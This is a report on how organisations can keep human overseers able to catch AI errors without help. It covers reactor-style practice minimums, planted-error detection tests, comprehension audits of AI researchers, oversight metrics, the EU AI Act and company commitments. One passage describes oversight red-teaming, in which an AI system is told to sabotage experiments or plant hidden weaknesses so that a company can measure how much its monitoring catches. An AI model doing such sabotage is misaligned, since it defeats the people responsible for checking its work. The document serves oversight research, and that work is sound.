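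In the US, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. According to Gan and Gan, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Every operator also takes a practical test each year and practises responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

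The shift rule amounts to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Those hours count even if nothing unusual happens, so the simulator exercises probably do more to maintain rarely used skills. The landing rule covers little of what the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator did badly, such as navigating without the flight computer.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing a rise in handling errors. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. The agency also had no easy way to find out how often pilots flew by hand, and therefore whether airlines had followed its advice.

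The evidence that such rules preserve skill is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience or time since flight school. But pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, and the study did not compare pilots under different rules. It also measured aircraft control skills, which seem to fade less than the mental skills needed to check a model.

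Gan and Gan suggest that organisations which rely on automated checkers copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors people must be able to detect, not by hours spent checking. This makes sense for model development, because an analyst could build one model in ten by hand and never learn that each contained a leak. In their simulation, guaranteeing that staff could detect half of the errors unaided did not raise total costs with the two weaker checkers, but raised them by about 15% with the strongest.

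### Measuring unaided detection with planted errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors people detect by testing them on work whose errors it already knows. A laboratory could take 200 analyses that independent experts have verified and plant an error in 100 of them, such as data leakage, a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. Staff who have not seen the analyses would review them with the usual automated checker switched off. The laboratory would count the faulty analyses they flagged and the sound ones they flagged by mistake.

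The same people would then review comparable cases with the checker on, and the laboratory would also score the checker alone. Suppose staff alone catch 50% of the errors and the checker alone catches 80%, each with false alarms on 5% of sound work. If their evidence is independent and people use all of it, Gan and Gan's formula predicts that together they will catch 91%. If they catch only 80%, the staff add nothing to the checker, perhaps because they defer to it or notice only what it notices. Retesting the checker on recent work could also reveal that it has stopped working well, for instance because the hospital has changed how it records data.

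These tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that, for the staff in this example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would estimate d′, a measure of how well people tell faulty work from sound work, with a standard error of about 0.25. With false alarms held at 5%, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 31% and 69%. Increasing the sound cases to 400 would cut the standard error to 0.16 and narrow the range to between 37% and 63%. The extra sound cases help because false alarms are rare, so their rate is the main source of uncertainty.

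The smaller test could show that a team was far short of a 90% target, but it could not detect the 15% loss of skill that the simulation assumes in each period without practice. By the same approximation, each of the two tests would need about 3,800 faulty and 3,800 sound cases for that loss to be twice its standard error. Gan and Gan recommend waiting longer between tests, using more cases or pooling results across people. At half an hour each, even 200 cases would take one reviewer 100 hours, so the method suits short code changes and excerpts better than whole models.

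A planted-error test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. If the hospital planted only mistakes in how the code splits the data, it would not learn whether staff can spot the return code. People may also look harder during a test than in an ordinary week, when errors are rarer and nobody has told them to expect any. Planting errors in normal work would be more realistic, but someone would have to make sure to remove every one before release.

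### An oral examination for AI researchers

A reviewer can score well on tests with planted errors and still not understand a project she has just approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it.

Each audit covers one contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on it, but the people who directed them and accepted the results answer for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. They study the code, results and records before telling the team about the audit. They may then decide that a meeting is unnecessary, unless the contribution was picked at random.

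The team is then called at short notice to a meeting like a thesis defence, which lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after the work was finished. Only one team member needs to be able to answer for each important aspect.

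The depth of understanding that auditors expect depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, including the datasets; how the code behaves; how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why the model's internal workings produce its behaviour, which researchers in general often cannot explain |

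If the hospital held such an audit, its analyst would need to understand the table of past stays deeply. An auditor could quickly find out whether she did by asking her when clerks fill in the return code.

The auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows adequate understanding of everything examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap in its understanding concerns a less important part or follows the departure of a key person. It fails if there is a significant gap in its understanding of an important part. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board,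 but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

An audit of understanding does not count errors of scientific judgment as failures. A team that knows exactly what it did but draws a poor conclusion from it can pass, so someone still has to check the result.

### How much a sample of audits can reveal

If a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

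1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 25% and 17 audits, this is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest quarterly budget. Rarer failures require many more audits:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

The calculation holds only if failures are independent and auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only 60% of failures, 17 audits would have a 94% chance of finding at least one, and a 99% chance would require 29 audits.

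A sample large enough to find one failure can also miss most of the others. If a company produced 400 contributions in a quarter and its staff did not understand 100 of them, 17 audits would find about four of those and leave about 96 in use. Finding four could still prompt a wider investigation. But if the true failure rate was 5%, there would be a 42% chance of all 17 audits passing, so a quarter without failed audits would be weak evidence against a less widespread problem.

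### Cost, cramming and the auditors themselves

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two outside auditors three months. It would use around 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, 17 audits a quarter would keep one and a half experts busy full time. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a hospital might struggle to.

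Staff could cram for the audit meeting. Auditors can make this harder by giving short notice and asking unexpected follow-up questions. They can also look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it. Cramming does improve the team's grasp of the audited work, but if staff cram, the result wouldn't show whether the team understands the contributions that nobody audits.

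The prospect of an audit might improve understanding throughout the company. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. However, under the proposal, failing an audit will not affect anyone's performance review. That should make people more candid, but it may weaken their incentive to prepare.

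The auditors need as much expertise as the specialists they question. Few independent organisations have it, and most of those depend on AI companies' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh findings. Auditors may also use AI to prepare, so an auditor whose own skills had declined could accept a fluent but wrong explanation. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately and aim to agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but both auditors could still miss the same errors.

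Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier AI company. The proposal's two worked examples are fictional, generated by an AI model and then edited by the researchers. If a pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work well or the test was poor. One way to tell would be to include a few people who had only skimmed a project and see whether the auditors failed them.

### Measuring oversight without examining anyone

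Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, several of which track oversight. They recommend starting by surveying AI's role in high-stakes decisions, using software to record how researchers spend their time, and listing what AI systems may do without human approval.

Tracking defects in AI-generated work would take more effort but reveal more. For a random sample of work, the company would record what kind of review each item received, how serious any defects were and when somebody found them. If people found serious defects later and later, review would probably be getting weaker. But a company might record few defects because its reviewers miss them. Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows how many there are.

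Another of the metrics, "oversight red-teaming", works much like a planted-error test. In a copy of its research environment, the company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, then measures how much its oversight catches. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated monitoring. A company could therefore score well even if its staff would catch little without the monitor.

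Records of how people work with agents might provide earlier warnings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends monitoring behaviour to test how well oversight works. Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how often people question an agent and how long they inspect its output. These measures, like the counts of review comments in open-source projects, can only indicate where auditors should look.

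Even with all these figures, a company would not know at what level to stop. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight requires people to keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the "cognitive integrity threshold". They propose regularly testing people without AI to see whether they are still above it. Bodkin and colleagues say the proposal does not specify how to apply the threshold at a frontier AI company.

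Gan and Gan's method can turn such a threshold into a number, at least for detecting a particular kind of error. A company still has to decide what share of those errors people must catch. If it chooses 90%, with false alarms on 5% of sound work, people need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and three of its articles deal with the competence of people who use or oversee AI. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

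The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the new text does not require any specific level of AI literacy. An organisation could therefore probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if its staff could not find an error afterwards.

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding but cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their capabilities and limitations, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

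Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The July amendments postponed these duties.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence. The two articles also concern people who oversee a system in use. If the hospital's model counted as high-risk, they would cover whoever supervised its use on the wards but would not require its analysts to maintain the skill to find a leak.

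*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, argues that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when intervention is needed. It calls for organisations to require regular practice without AI instead of leaving it to individuals. The AI Act sets no minimum amount of practice comparable to the shifts required of reactor operators.

US bank regulators have detailed guidance on managing model risk, which Bodkin and colleagues describe as the most mature discipline of its kind. The 2026 revision of the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

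### What the AI companies have promised

No leading AI company appears to have publicly committed to maintaining its staff's ability to check models without AI. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that requires a company to show that the responsible people understand their work before it may continue. Companies may have unpublished internal rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To certify a company, auditors check that management processes exist, but not that staff understand the systems they build. Both companies also publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit.

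Both have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this. Neither promise includes testing what staff understand, although evaluators with such access would already have most of what they need to audit that understanding.
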